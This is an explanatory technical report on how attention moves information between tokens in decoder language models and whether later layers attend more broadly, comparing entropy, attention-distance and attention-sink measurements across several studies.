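# How Information Flows Through Attention in Decoder Language Models, and Whether Later Layers Attend More Broadly

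## How attention passes information between tokens

A decoder language model, such as GPT-3 or Llama 2, is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next piece is. To generate text, it picks a likely next piece, appends it and repeats the computation. The design comes from the transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) built for machine translation and described in *Attention Is All You Need*. The original transformer had an encoder, which processed the source sentence, and a decoder, which produced the translation. Many later language models keep only the decoder.

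Attention is the step in which the model brings information from other tokens into its computation at a given token. Every other step works on one token at a time, so tracing how an early token influenced a later one requires following the attention. Attention weights are easy to record, and they seem to explain this influence because they give every token a share. One interpretation is that later layers attend more broadly because they deal with meaning rather than wording, but whether that is right depends largely on what the weights measure.

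### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Details as small as a preceding space can change the split. In an example from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), "Ralph" is one token after a space but two tokens, "R" and "alph", without one. The model then looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. This list had 512 entries in the original transformer and can have tens of thousands in a large model. The model also needs information about word order, which Vaswani and colleagues supplied by adding a second vector that encodes the token's position.

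The result is the starting state of the residual stream, the running vector at each position. A stack of layers then works on it: six in the original decoder, 96 in GPT-3. In a decoder-only model each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, and both add their output to the stream:

x′ = x + attention output

x″ = x′ + feed-forward output

Each block adds its output to the residual stream without overwriting what is there, so one layer's output stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it by adding the opposite. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and carries information between layers.

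The feed-forward block multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. It does this separately for each token, using the same two matrices at every position. These blocks hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, so they do much of the model's computation, but they don't move information between tokens.

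After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. The next-token prediction therefore depends directly on that vector alone. After the text "The keys to the cabinet", "are" is a better continuation than "is" because "keys" is plural. But the vector at the final position started out as the vector for "cabinet", and with only feed-forward blocks, the model could learn little more than which tokens tend to follow "cabinet". Only attention can move information between positions, so it has to carry the information that "keys" is plural from the second position to the fifth.

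### One attention head, step by step

An attention block consists of several attention heads that run in parallel, eight per layer in the original transformer. Each head has its own learned matrices, with which it computes three shorter vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query of the current position with the keys of the positions it may read from. Where the match is good, it fetches more of the value. For all positions at once, Vaswani and colleagues write this as

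Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is the number of entries in a key (64 in their model). For one position i the formula comes to three steps:

1. Score each position j: s(i, j) = (query i · key j) / √d.
2. Turn the scores into weights with the softmax: w(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) divided by the sum of exp(s(i, k)) over all positions k up to and including i.
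3. Add up the values, each multiplied by its weight. A further matrix brings the result to the length of the residual stream.

The attention weight w(i, j) is the share of attention, between 0 and 1, that position i gives to position j in this head. Suppose a head at the third position has scores of 2, 1 and 0 for the first, second and third positions. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 11.11, and dividing by the sum gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling the scores to 4, 2 and 0 gives weights of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, which keeps the ranking of the positions but concentrates the attention more on the first. If the three scores were equal, each weight would be 0.33. The weights depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change them.

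Attention divides each dot product by √d, where d is the number of entries in each query and key vector. If those entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product of a query and a key has variance d, so vectors with more entries tend to produce larger gaps between scores. Vaswani and colleagues scaled the scores because they suspected that large dot products push the softmax into a region where the training signal nearly vanishes.

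The weights a head assigns from a given position always sum to 1, so they cannot all be zero. When nothing in the text matches that position's query, the weight often goes to the first position, which then acts as an attention sink (a position that receives much attention although it carries little meaning).

The causal mask is the restriction to positions up to i in the second step, which lets a position attend only to itself and earlier positions. In practice, the model sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity, so their exponentials become zero. The first position can attend only to itself, with weight 1 in every head, while the five-hundredth can attend to 500 positions. Any measure of how widely a head spreads its attention has to account for that difference.

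Each head adds its output to the residual stream. Vaswani and colleagues instead describe joining the heads' outputs end to end and multiplying the result by one large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues show that the two descriptions are mathematically the same. A layer with twelve heads has twelve sets of attention weights for each position, and these can be quite different from one another. Researchers who report "the attention of a layer" must therefore choose how to summarize these sets, and they usually average them.

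### Where a head reads and what it reads

Queries and keys determine the attention weight, while the values and the output matrix, which play no part in the softmax, determine what information moves between tokens. The formula therefore supports a weaker claim than the usual reading of the weight. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, gives that usual reading when it says the weight "directly quantifies the proportion of information" that one token retrieves from another. Elhage and colleagues illustrate the separation with a thought experiment in which you run the model once, record all the attention weights, and run it again with those weights frozen. The frozen weights fix the routes between tokens but not the information that travels along them.

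A position can receive a large attention weight and still contribute little, as some made-up numbers show. Suppose the first position has a weight of 0.67 and a value vector of length 0.1, while the second has a weight of 0.24 and a value vector of length 3. The first then contributes a vector of length 0.07 and the second one of length 0.72, about ten times as long, although the second received only about a quarter of the attention. This can matter in real models, because Elhage and colleagues point out that heads sometimes use certain tokens as a resting position, and that the values there are small.

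The size of a head's contribution doesn't determine what information it carries either. A head often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions of a much longer vector, so it passes on a small part of what a position holds. At "keys", that part might be the plural, the identity of the word, or the fact that it is a noun, and the attention weight could be 0.67 in all three cases.

By layer 20, the vector at a position no longer represents only the token there, because earlier attention blocks have added information from other tokens. An attention weight between two positions in a later layer therefore does not necessarily connect the two words at those positions.

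### Many routes to the last position

In "The keys to the cabinet", a head in layer 5 might copy the information that "keys" is plural directly from "keys" to "cabinet". Or a head in layer 3 might copy it from "keys" to the second "the", and a head in layer 8 might then copy it from there to "cabinet". Someone who inspected only layer 8 would see attention going to "the" and might conclude that the article itself mattered.

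The weights multiply along an indirect route. If the head in layer 8 attends from "cabinet" to "the" with weight 0.5, and the head in layer 3 attends from "the" to "keys" with weight 0.6, the combined weight from "cabinet" to "keys" is 0.3. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. Its attention pattern is the product of the two heads' attention matrices, and it also has a combined matrix for the content.

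The number of possible routes grows rapidly with the number of layers and the distance between positions. At each layer, information either stays where it is or moves to a later position. Two layers allow three routes from the first position to the third: a direct move in the first layer, a direct move in the second, or a move of one position in each. Twelve layers allow 167,960 routes from the first position to the tenth, even without counting which head carries each move. A model with twelve layers of twelve heads has 144 heads but 9,504 pairs in which a head in a later layer could build on one in an earlier layer. Experiments are needed to determine which of these a trained model uses.

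An earlier head can also influence a later one without supplying any of the content it copies. Elhage and colleagues describe a two-step mechanism of this kind, in which the later head is called an induction head. Suppose a text contains "Harry Potter" and, some lines later, "Harry" again. A head in an early layer writes into each position a trace of the token before it, so the position of "Potter" carries a trace of "Harry". At the second "Harry", a later head attends to "Potter" because of that trace and raises the probability that "Potter" comes next. The later head's weights show attention from the second "Harry" to "Potter", but they don't show the early head that made the match possible. Multiplying weights along routes misses this kind of influence because the early head changed where the later one attended, not what it copied.

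Because information can take many routes through the layers, an output can depend on many tokens even if no single head attends broadly. For example, one head in each layer might split its weight evenly between its own position and one earlier position, which is about as narrow as attention can be while still moving information between positions. The number of tokens that can influence a position can then double with each layer, reaching 1,024 after ten layers.

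### The claim and its four parts

This report examines the claim that later layers spread their attention more evenly because they handle higher-level meaning, and that this makes the model's outputs hard to trace back to particular inputs. An early, related claim appears in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019), which reports that in the smallest version of GPT-2, attention reaches farthest back in the deepest layers, with large differences between heads. But attention can reach far back without being spread widely, as when a head puts all its weight on one token 500 positions back.

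*On Linearizing Structured Data in Encoder-Decoder Language Models* (2024) studies a model that turns questions into database queries. It takes the more distributed attention in the model's high layers, along with tests that corrupted the attention, as a sign that those layers gather information. These layers are in an encoder, which has no causal mask, so the inference does not automatically apply to decoders.

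The claim contains four assertions, and each could be true or false without settling the rest:

1. Attention weights spread out with depth.
2. The broad attention in later layers affects the output.
3. It reflects high-level understanding.
4. It makes outputs harder to attribute to parts of the input.

Researchers can test whether attention spreads out in later layers by comparing recorded attention weights, using the same texts and the same measure of spread for every layer. They also need to look at individual heads, because opposite trends can cancel out in an average. Mathematical analysis can suggest what to expect in deep layers. Neither method shows that broad attention has any effect, since a head may spread its weight over a thousand positions and take almost no information from them.

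To establish an effect on the output, a researcher has to change the model's computation and compare the predictions. The researcher can block attention between chosen positions, delete stored tokens in chosen layers, or replace a head's output with zeros, an average, or its output on another text. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons for caution. Zeros and noise can push a model into states that it never reaches in normal use, which exaggerates the effect. Later components can also compensate for the loss, which makes a head's contribution look smaller than it was. Measuring the size of the vectors that a head moves avoids both problems but does not show whether later layers use them.

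The claim about understanding is the hardest to test, partly because "high-level" is vague. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) distinguishes three more definite kinds of understanding: grasping a concept, where one internal representation unites many descriptions of the same thing; grasping facts that connect concepts; and grasping principles that unify many facts. None of these definitions includes wide attention. A model might recognise a concept from a single token, and it might average over a thousand tokens just to detect which language the text is in.

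Researchers usually study this question with probes, small classifiers trained to predict a property, such as part of speech or sentiment, from the residual stream. A successful probe shows that a layer contains the information, but not that the model uses it. Beckmann and Queloz cite accounts on which a representation must also play a causal role in the model's behaviour. Even showing that the model uses the information would not link it to diffuse attention. To establish that link, researchers would need to show that blocking the diffuse heads removes the abstract information, while blocking concentrated heads to the same degree does not.

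The test of the claim about attribution is faithfulness, which is how well the scores a method assigns to parts of the input match the effect of removing or changing those parts. Ferrando and colleagues describe methods that compute these scores from gradients (how sensitive the output is to small changes in each input), from perturbing the input, or from how tokens mix inside the model. If the claim is true, faithfulness should fall as attention becomes more diffuse, with text length and task held equal. Finding that attribution is difficult would not be enough to support the claim, because the many routes through the layers could make it difficult even in a model whose every head attended to one or two tokens.

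## How widely each layer spreads its attention

To test whether attention spreads out with depth, researchers need to measure how widely each position distributes its attention weights. They mostly use entropy, and some use average attention distance. A head can be broad by one measure and narrow by the other, and both measures change sharply if researchers exclude the first token, where attention sinks usually form.

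### Measures of spread

In one head, the attention entropy of position i is

H(i) = −Σ w(i, j) log w(i, j)

where the sum runs over the i positions it can see. Entropy is 0 if one token gets all the weight. It reaches its maximum, log i, if every visible token gets the same weight. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

The exponential of the entropy, exp(H), is easier to picture. It is the effective number of tokens, meaning the number of equally weighted tokens that would produce the same entropy. A head that splits its weight equally among five tokens has an entropy of 1.61 nats and an effective number of 5, regardless of the text's length.

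Some researchers divide entropy by its maximum, log i, to get a value between 0 and 1. This normalised entropy shows how close a head comes to spreading its attention evenly over all the tokens available to it, but equal values can stand for very different numbers of tokens. At 0.5, the effective number is 10 in a text of 100 tokens and 100 in a text of 10,000. A head that always attends evenly to ten tokens would score 0.5 in the shorter text and 0.25 in the longer one.

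Mean attention distance is the average number of tokens that attention reaches back, with each token counted according to its weight:

D(i) = Σ w(i, j) (i − j)

Suppose that, at the eighth token of a text, a head puts 0.80 of its attention on the first token and splits the other 0.20 equally among the remaining seven, including the eighth itself, so that each gets about 0.029. The first token adds 0.18 nats to the entropy and the other seven together add 0.71. The total of 0.89 nats is 43% of the 2.08-nat maximum for eight tokens and corresponds to about 2.4 effective tokens. The mean distance is 0.80 × 7 + 0.20 × 3 = 6.2 tokens. By these measures, the head concentrates its attention on very few tokens and attends far back in the text.

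If we drop the first token and rescale the other weights to sum to 1, each of the seven remaining tokens gets one seventh. The entropy is then 1.95 nats, the effective number is 7, and the mean distance falls to 3. The normalised entropy is 1, its maximum, so the same row now looks as diffuse as possible.

Both calculations are correct, and a simple formula connects them. If s is the share of attention on the first token, then

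H = h(s) + (1 − s) × H(rest), with h(s) = −s log s − (1 − s) log(1 − s)

where H(rest) is the entropy of the other weights after rescaling. In the example this gives 0.50 + 0.20 × 1.95 = 0.89. The larger s is, the less the total depends on how the head treats the ordinary tokens. If the first token takes 0.97 and the head spreads the remaining 0.03 evenly over 999 others, the entropy is 0.34 nats, or 1.4 effective tokens.

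### Reach and spread in GPT-2

*Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (Vig and Belinkov, 2019) includes an early layer-by-layer profile of attention. It covers all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, measured on 10,000 sentences from English Wikipedia that averaged about 28 tokens. On average, 57% of attention went to the first token, and some heads gave it more than 97%. Vig and Belinkov excluded this attention as uninformative. To calculate entropy, they rescaled the remaining attention and skipped positions that gave the first token more than 90%, because rescaling would have inflated the tiny amount left.

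Mean attention distance peaked in the deepest layers but didn't rise steadily with depth. The first two layers attended farther back than the next three. Diffuse attention may explain this, since many heads in the first two layers had high entropy and one spread its attention roughly evenly over all previous tokens.

The head with the longest reach, in the sixth of the twelve layers, had a mean distance of 14.2 tokens but an entropy of only 0.41, or about 1.5 effective tokens. It attends to individual words in repeated phrases, which often lie far apart. Evenly spread attention could hardly produce such a distance in ordinary sentences. In a 28-token sentence, a head that spread its weight uniformly at every position would average only about 7 tokens. Vig and Belinkov found a correlation of 0.61 between distance and entropy across all heads, so diffuse heads tended to reach farther, with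 plenty of exceptions.

The long attention distances in the deepest layers therefore don't show that those layers attend broadly. Some of their heads are quite selective. One attends from an acronym to the words it stands for, and another from the end of a noun phrase to its main noun, such as from "Germany" back to "prospects" in a phrase about the prospects of assistance in a war with Germany. Single sentences are also too short to allow much long-range attention. GPT-2 small is old and shallow, so it is a poor guide to how depth works in later models.

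### Mix, compress, refine

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo et al., 2025) proposes that decoder models process text in three phases, called Mix-Compress-Refine. Attention is broad in about the first 20% of layers. From there to about 85% of the depth, heads give much of their weight to the first token, which limits how much information moves between the other tokens. In the last 15%, many heads switch to narrow patterns, such as attending to the current token or the one just before it. These boundaries are approximate, and in some models the broad phase lasts for only one layer.

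The evidence on spread comes from a mixing score, which is the entropy of each position's attention weights, averaged over all positions in the text and all heads in the layer. The score falls from 0.70–0.75 to 0.3–0.4 after the first few layers. The published formula doesn't divide by the maximum possible entropy, but the values are probably fractions of it, because 0.7 nats would mean attention split about evenly between only two tokens, which isn't broad. If so, and ignoring differences between positions, a score of 0.7 in a 1,000-token text is equivalent to attention spread evenly over about 126 tokens, and 0.35 to about 11.

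In most of the models, the score stays low through the final layers. Bloom 1.7B is the exception, and its attention broadens again in the last layers. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues attribute this to position encoding. The other models use rotary embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. This makes it easy for a head to attend to a particular position, such as the previous token. The team thinks Bloom cannot form such sharp patterns because it lacks these embeddings. This explanation is plausible, but Bloom was the only model in the comparison without rotary embeddings, and its training also differed from that of the others.

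The mixing score can't distinguish the middle phase from the last one, because a head has an entropy of 0 whether every position attends only to the first token or only to itself. The team therefore counted sink heads separately, defining them as heads in which the positions in a text give the first token an average weight of at least 0.3. In the middle layers of Llama 3 8B, 85% to 100% of heads were sink heads. Another index compared each head's attention to the first token with its attention from each position to itself. Heads in the early layers gave little weight to either. Sink heads became common deeper in the model, and the middle to late layers also contained heads in which positions attended to themselves or divided their weight between themselves and the first token.

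The word "compress" refers to a different entropy, one that has nothing directly to do with attention weights. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues put the residual-stream vectors of all tokens at one layer into a matrix and computed its singular values. The squares of these values show how much of the vectors' total squared length lies along each of several perpendicular directions. The entropy of those shares is low if nearly all of the length lies along one direction. A single very long vector is enough to cause this. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Let α, between 0 and 1, express how well the others line up with it. Then the largest squared singular value is at least

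M + αR, out of a total of M + R

If M is 100 times R, one direction holds at least 99% of the total, even with α at 0.

Such a vector appears in real models. The first token's vector grows by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 within the first few layers, at about the depth where the sinks form. When the team removed the feed-forward output that produces this growth, both the compression and the sinks disappeared in Llama 3 8B, but only the compression disappeared in Pythia 410M. A drop in the entropy of the representations therefore does not reliably show that attention has narrowed, so attention entropy needs to be measured separately.

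The choice of text also affects some layers more than others. The team compared the prompts that produced the strongest and weakest sinks among 20,000 educational web texts. The amount of mixing in the early layers hardly differed between the two groups, but sink strength in the middle and last layers clearly did. Measurements from a single kind of prompt could therefore be reliable for the early layers but misleading for the later ones.

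### An entropy curve with several turns

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) also report three phases in *Sparse Growing Transformer*, but with a different shape. They were developing a training method that applies selected attention heads more than once, and they used entropy to choose the heads. They measured Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B on 100 examples from each of 11 tasks, including mathematics, programming and questions about long documents. The tasks' average input lengths ranged from 78 to 3,760 tokens. They computed the entropy of the last token's attention only, including its attention to the first token, then divided it by the maximum possible entropy and averaged the result over the heads in each layer.

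Entropy fell sharply in the first layers, then rose gradually and declined in the middle of the model. It rose again in the deep layers and fell just before the output. All three models showed a similar pattern across the tasks. Attention therefore broadens across a stretch of late layers, but it does not broaden steadily with depth.

In Qwen3-0.6B, which has 28 layers, Chen and colleagues found four heads whose normalised entropy stayed above 0.5 on all 11 tasks, three in layer 1 and one in layer 2. Three other heads, in layers 4, 25 and 28, stayed below 0.06 on every task. With 3,000 tokens of text, a value of 0.5 means about 55 effective tokens, and 0.06 means fewer than two. Some late heads may still be broad on particular tasks, since a head had to pass the threshold on every task to be included.

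The two Qwen3 models had very similar entropy patterns, head by head, despite their different sizes. Chen and colleagues infer that the pattern depends on the number of layers and heads, which the two models share. But both models come from the same family, so similar training could also explain the match.

A second study from 2026 can be used to check the curve. In *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models*, Adeseye, Adeseye and colleagues (2026) recorded attention while four models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters answered questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models' answers are true rather than merely plausible. They averaged entropy over the generated tokens and didn't divide it by its maximum. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, layer 1 had the highest entropy, at 2.79 nats, followed by layers 8, 9, 7 and 10. The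 five lowest were layers 3, 2, 14, 13 and 16, in that order.

Layer 15 is not among the five lowest layers, so its entropy must be higher than layer 14's 1.17 nats and layer 16's 1.38. In order of depth, entropy starts high, drops at layers 2 and 3, rises to a broad peak around layers 7 to 10, drops again, rises at layer 15 and falls at layer 16. Chen and colleagues found the same sequence of rises and falls with different texts, queries and entropy scaling. This is fairly good evidence that the curve is a property of the model and not of one way of measuring it.

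The other three models don't all fit this pattern. In Qwen3-1.7B, entropy was highest at layer 2 (3.15 nats) and lowest at layer 25 of 28 (0.84). In Gemma 3 1B, it was highest at layer 9 of 26 and lowest at layer 18. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, it was lowest at layer 1 and highest at layer 8 of 28, so a broad first layer is common but not universal. All four models had their most diffuse layer in the first half.

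Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to other designs in *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*. They trained a decoder, an encoder-decoder and a mixture-of-experts model (which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward blocks) on coloured-grid puzzles. On selected tasks, the three models differed in how concentrated their attention was. Nishat and colleagues call this evidence exploratory and note that the models also differ in pretraining, tokenization and size, so the difference in design may not be the cause.

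### Even attention with low entropy

The result closest to the claim that later layers attend more broadly comes from Llama-3-8B. In *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, Lei and Cooper (2025) gave the model prompts such as "In the periodic table of elements, the group of Mg is", covering 50 elements and two attributes. For each of the 32 layers, they averaged across all heads the attention from "is" to the other tokens. Attention concentrated on the element and the attribute in the middle layers. It was more even in the later layers, which they took as a sign that the model was integrating broader context.

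However, they also report that entropy was relatively high in the middle layers and lower in the later ones, except for the last. With a fixed number of visible tokens, more even attention has higher entropy, so the two observations can't both describe the full set of weights. An attention sink would resolve the contradiction. With eight tokens again, a middle layer might give 0.50 to the first token, 0.20 each to the element and the attribute, and 0.02 to each of the other five, for an entropy of 1.38 nats. A later layer that gives 0.80 to the first token and spreads the rest evenly has an entropy of 0.89 nats. The later layer's attention is more even across the seven tokens after the first, but its total entropy is lower.

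Lei and Cooper don't say how they handled the first token, so this explanation is an inference. It is consistent with the strong sinks that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured in the same model. If it is right, the evenly spread attention in the later layers makes up a small part of the total weight, and the case for broad integration is weaker than it appears on a plot of the ordinary tokens.

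### Why the profiles differ

| Study | Models and text | Queries | Measure | Profile across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vig and Belinkov | GPT-2 small; Wikipedia sentences | All positions | Distance and entropy, first token excluded | Distance greatest in the deepest layers; many diffuse heads in the first two |
| Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | Several decoders; mathematics problems for the sink counts | All positions | Mean entropy and share of sink heads | Broad early, sinks in the middle, narrow late; Bloom 1.7B broadens again |
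| Lei and Cooper | Llama-3-8B; prompts about chemical elements | The token "is" | Weights averaged over heads, and entropy | Late attention more even but lower in entropy, except in the last layer |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B; 11 tasks | Last position | Entropy divided by its maximum, first token included | Sharp fall, rise and decline, late rise, final fall |
| Adeseye and colleagues | Four models of 1–1.7 billion parameters; TruthfulQA | Generated tokens | Entropy in nats | Most diffuse layer in the first half in all four |

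The most important difference between these studies is how they handle the attention sink. Only Vig and Belinkov clearly removed the first token, and they did so in the oldest model. Low entropy in the later layers of the newer models could mean that heads focus on a few useful tokens, or that they put most of their weight on the first token and scatter the rest. Telling these cases apart requires the first token's share and the entropy of the remaining weights for every head. Without both numbers, the newer results are evidence against attention broadening steadily when the first token is included, but they don't show how the smaller share on ordinary tokens changes with depth.

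Averaging over heads can mislead in two ways. Averaging the entropies can give a layer with one very diffuse head and several narrow ones the same score as a layer of moderately diffuse heads. Averaging the attention weights first can make narrow heads look diffuse. If two heads each put all their weight on a different token, each has an entropy of 0, but their average puts 0.5 on each token and has an entropy of 0.69 nats. With 32 such heads, it would be 3.47 nats. Lei and Cooper averaged the attention weights of Llama-3-8B's 32 heads per layer, so the even attention in late layers might come partly from narrow heads that attend to different tokens.

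The mixture of heads in a layer also changes as a model learns. Chen and colleagues trained a Llama-style model with 573 million parameters from scratch and tracked the entropy of every head. Entropy generally fell during training. The differences between heads grew quickly and then shrank in the deep layers, but kept growing in the shallow layers. Two layers with the same average entropy can therefore contain very different heads, and a profile from an early checkpoint may not match the finished model's.

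Text length matters mainly for comparisons between studies or models. Adeseye and colleagues found that attention entropy rose in all four models between the first and last fifth of an answer, and concluded that attention becomes more diffuse during generation. In Llama-3.2-1B, for example, it rose from 1.45 to 2.12 nats. But the number of visible tokens rises as well. Dividing each figure by the logarithm of the average text length at that stage gives a rough correction:

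- Llama-3.2-1B goes from 0.33 to 0.36.
- Qwen3-1.7B stays at 0.37.
- Gemma 3 1B falls from 0.59 to 0.53.
- The DeepSeek model falls from 0.60 to 0.56.

So these models attend to more tokens as the text grows, but their spread is not clearly a larger fraction of the maximum. Text length also affects the ranking of the models, because the DeepSeek model wrote an average of 26 tokens per answer while Qwen3-1.7B wrote 431. But length can't explain differences between the layers of one model on the same text, as long as every layer can attend to all earlier tokens.

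The choice of query position also affects measured entropy, because the causal mask lowers the maximum entropy at early positions. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a head that attended evenly to every available token would have an entropy of 6.91 nats at the last position but an average of 5.91 over all positions. In a text of 28 tokens, the figures would be 3.33 and 2.42. The encoder model BERT has no causal mask, so all of its positions have the same maximum and its entropies need no correction for position. Its layer profiles are therefore not directly comparable with those of a decoder.

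A single query has the opposite weakness, because it may be unusual. At the word "is" before a missing fact, the model has to retrieve something specific, which it may not have to do at a comma in the middle of a paragraph. Measuring only the last position does have an advantage in the last layer. Attention at earlier positions in that layer cannot affect the prediction of the token after the text, because no later attention block can carry its result to the last position, so an average over all positions consists almost entirely of weights that don't affect that prediction.

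The last layer often differs from the layers before it, but not always in the same direction. Lei and Cooper found higher entropy there, while Chen and colleagues found that entropy falls at the end. Changes in the first token's vector suggest how both could happen. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report that late in the model, the other tokens' vectors grow while the first token's vector levels off or shrinks, so the gap between them narrows from more than a thousandfold to less than tenfold. If the sink weakens, entropy rises when its weight moves to many tokens but stays low when the weight moves to the current position or the one before it. Averaging the last few layers together could hide such a change.

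### Models that alternate windows and full attention

Some models interleave full-attention layers with many sliding-window layers, where each position can attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens. A single entropy curve through both types of layer is hard to interpret. With a window of 128 tokens, entropy can't exceed 4.85 nats, while a full-attention layer at position 4,096 can reach 8.32. Even if every head spread its attention evenly, the curve would zigzag between these values, and the mean distance would alternate between about 64 and 2,048 tokens. Dividing each layer's entropy by the logarithm of the number of tokens it can attend to removes the zigzag from the entropy curve, but it also hides the fact that the windowed layers can attend to only 3% of the text.

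Windows also interfere with the sink, because windowed layers can't attend directly to the first token once a text is longer than the window. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues studied the 20-billion-parameter version of GPT OSS, an open-weight OpenAI model that alternates windowed and full-attention layers. They found that the share of heads with a sink on the first token rose and fell from layer to layer. They suggest that the windows cause this, because the first token becomes fully visible again in each full-attention layer.

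Their measurement covers sinks, not the spread of attention, but it suggests that windowed layers could look more diffuse than full-attention ones. If a full-attention head at position 4,096 gives 0.80 of its weight to the first token and spreads the rest evenly, its entropy is 2.16 nats, or about 9 effective tokens. A windowed head that spreads its weight evenly over 128 tokens has 128 effective tokens. Trained windowed heads might not spread their weight this evenly, because they might use a token inside the window as a sink in place of the first token.

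In GPT OSS, each head has a learned score that is included in the softmax but belongs to no token, so the weights on the real tokens sum to less than 1. Before computing entropy, a researcher has to either count the missing share as an extra position or rescale the token weights to sum to 1. This choice can change the result as much as dropping the first token does in a model without this score.

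Gemma 3 1B, one of the models in the TruthfulQA study, also combines the two types, with five windowed layers before each full-attention layer. Its full-attention layers are 6, 12, 18 and 24, and layer 18 had the lowest entropy of all 26. The answers averaged 133 tokens, well within the model's 512-token window, so every layer could attend to the whole text of a typical answer. The window limit therefore can't explain layer 18's lower entropy. Training may have made the full-attention layers more selective, but one layer in one small model is weak evidence for that.

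## Which tokens draw the most attention

In most heads of a decoder model, a few tokens receive far more attention than the rest. Some hold information that the model uses, and others are attention sinks. Researchers use several rules to identify high-attention tokens, and these rules don't always select the same ones.

### Rules for picking them out

The simplest rule for identifying attention sinks compares each token's attention score with the average, which is 1/N in a text of N tokens. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Harnessing Hidden Attention Sinks*, count a token as a sink in a given head if its score is more than five times the average. They chose five after plotting the scores on several datasets and finding a clear gap between the high scores and the rest.

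Another rule is to add up all the attention a token receives from itself and every later token. Methods that delete stored tokens to save memory often rank tokens by this sum.

Summing or averaging attention across heads can hide a token that only one head attends to strongly. *Speculative Prefill* (2025), a method for processing long prompts faster, therefore scores each token by the largest attention weight it receives in any head of any layer. Using only the last token's attention would favour tokens near the start and end of the text, so the method first generates several more tokens and averages the maxima over them. However, a token that is an attention sink in just one head also gets a high score.

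Researchers can also count heads. For token k in a text of T tokens, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, compute

α(k) = Σ w(i, k) / (T − k + 1)

where the sum runs over the positions i from k to T. This is the average attention that token k receives from the positions that can see it. They then report the share of the model's heads in which α(k) is above 0.3. For the first token of 64-token texts, that share is 77% in GPT-2 XL, 92% in Llama 2 7B, 97% in Mistral 7B and 99% in Llama 3 8B. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) applies a similar rule to each layer separately.

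A head that gives the first token 0.31 of its attention counts toward the 99% of heads as much as one that gives it 0.97, so the first token can receive far less than 99% of the attention. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) found that the first token in GPT-2 Medium received 52% of the attention and was the most attended token in 76% of all pairs of a head and a query position. Gu and colleagues see no principled way to choose the cutoff of 0.3, and they compare models only at a fixed text length because the share of heads above it tends to fall as texts get longer.

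### The advantage of coming first

Rules that add up attention favour early tokens even when a head has no preference at all. Suppose a text has four tokens and each position splits its attention evenly over the tokens it can see:

| Query position | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | – | – |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | – |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
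| Sum | 2.08 | 1.08 | 0.58 | 0.25 |

The first token's sum is more than eight times the last token's. Dividing each token's sum by the number of positions that can attend to it gives 0.52, 0.36, 0.29 and 0.25. A smaller gap remains because early positions spread their attention over fewer tokens.

Multiplying each weight by the number of tokens its query can attend to removes the bias. Every weight in the table then becomes 1, as does every token's average. A token with a corrected value of 3 receives three times as much attention as it would if attention were spread evenly. The corrected weights have to be averaged because summing them would give the tokens totals of 4, 3, 2 and 1.

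The bias is large enough to make the first token look like a sink when it isn't one. With perfectly even attention, the first token's average is (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) / N, which is more than five times 1/N in any text of 83 tokens or more. The cutoff of 0.3 is less prone to this error, because even attention over 64 tokens gives the first token an average of only 0.07. Real sinks receive much more attention than the bias adds, so the correction matters mostly for tokens near the cutoff.

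*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) uses attention to decide which tokens of an answer should count most when a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. It replaces the weights of the first few tokens in each answer with the average weight and rescales the others. If it does this to the first two tokens of a ten-token answer, each gets 0.1 and the other eight share 0.8 in their original proportions. This works if answers open with stock phrases, as those in the paper's dataset usually did, but it would also discard a real preference for an answer that begins with "No".

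### Why the first token becomes a sink

Kaul and colleagues tested whether sinks form because a head's weights must sum to 1. They trained two small GPT-2 models, one with the ordinary softmax and one with a version that adds 1 to the denominator, which lets the weights sum to less than 1. If three tokens all score −3, for example, the ordinary softmax gives each a weight of 0.33 and the modified one 0.04. The first token received 46% of the attention in the ordinary model and 4% in the modified one, which performed just as well.

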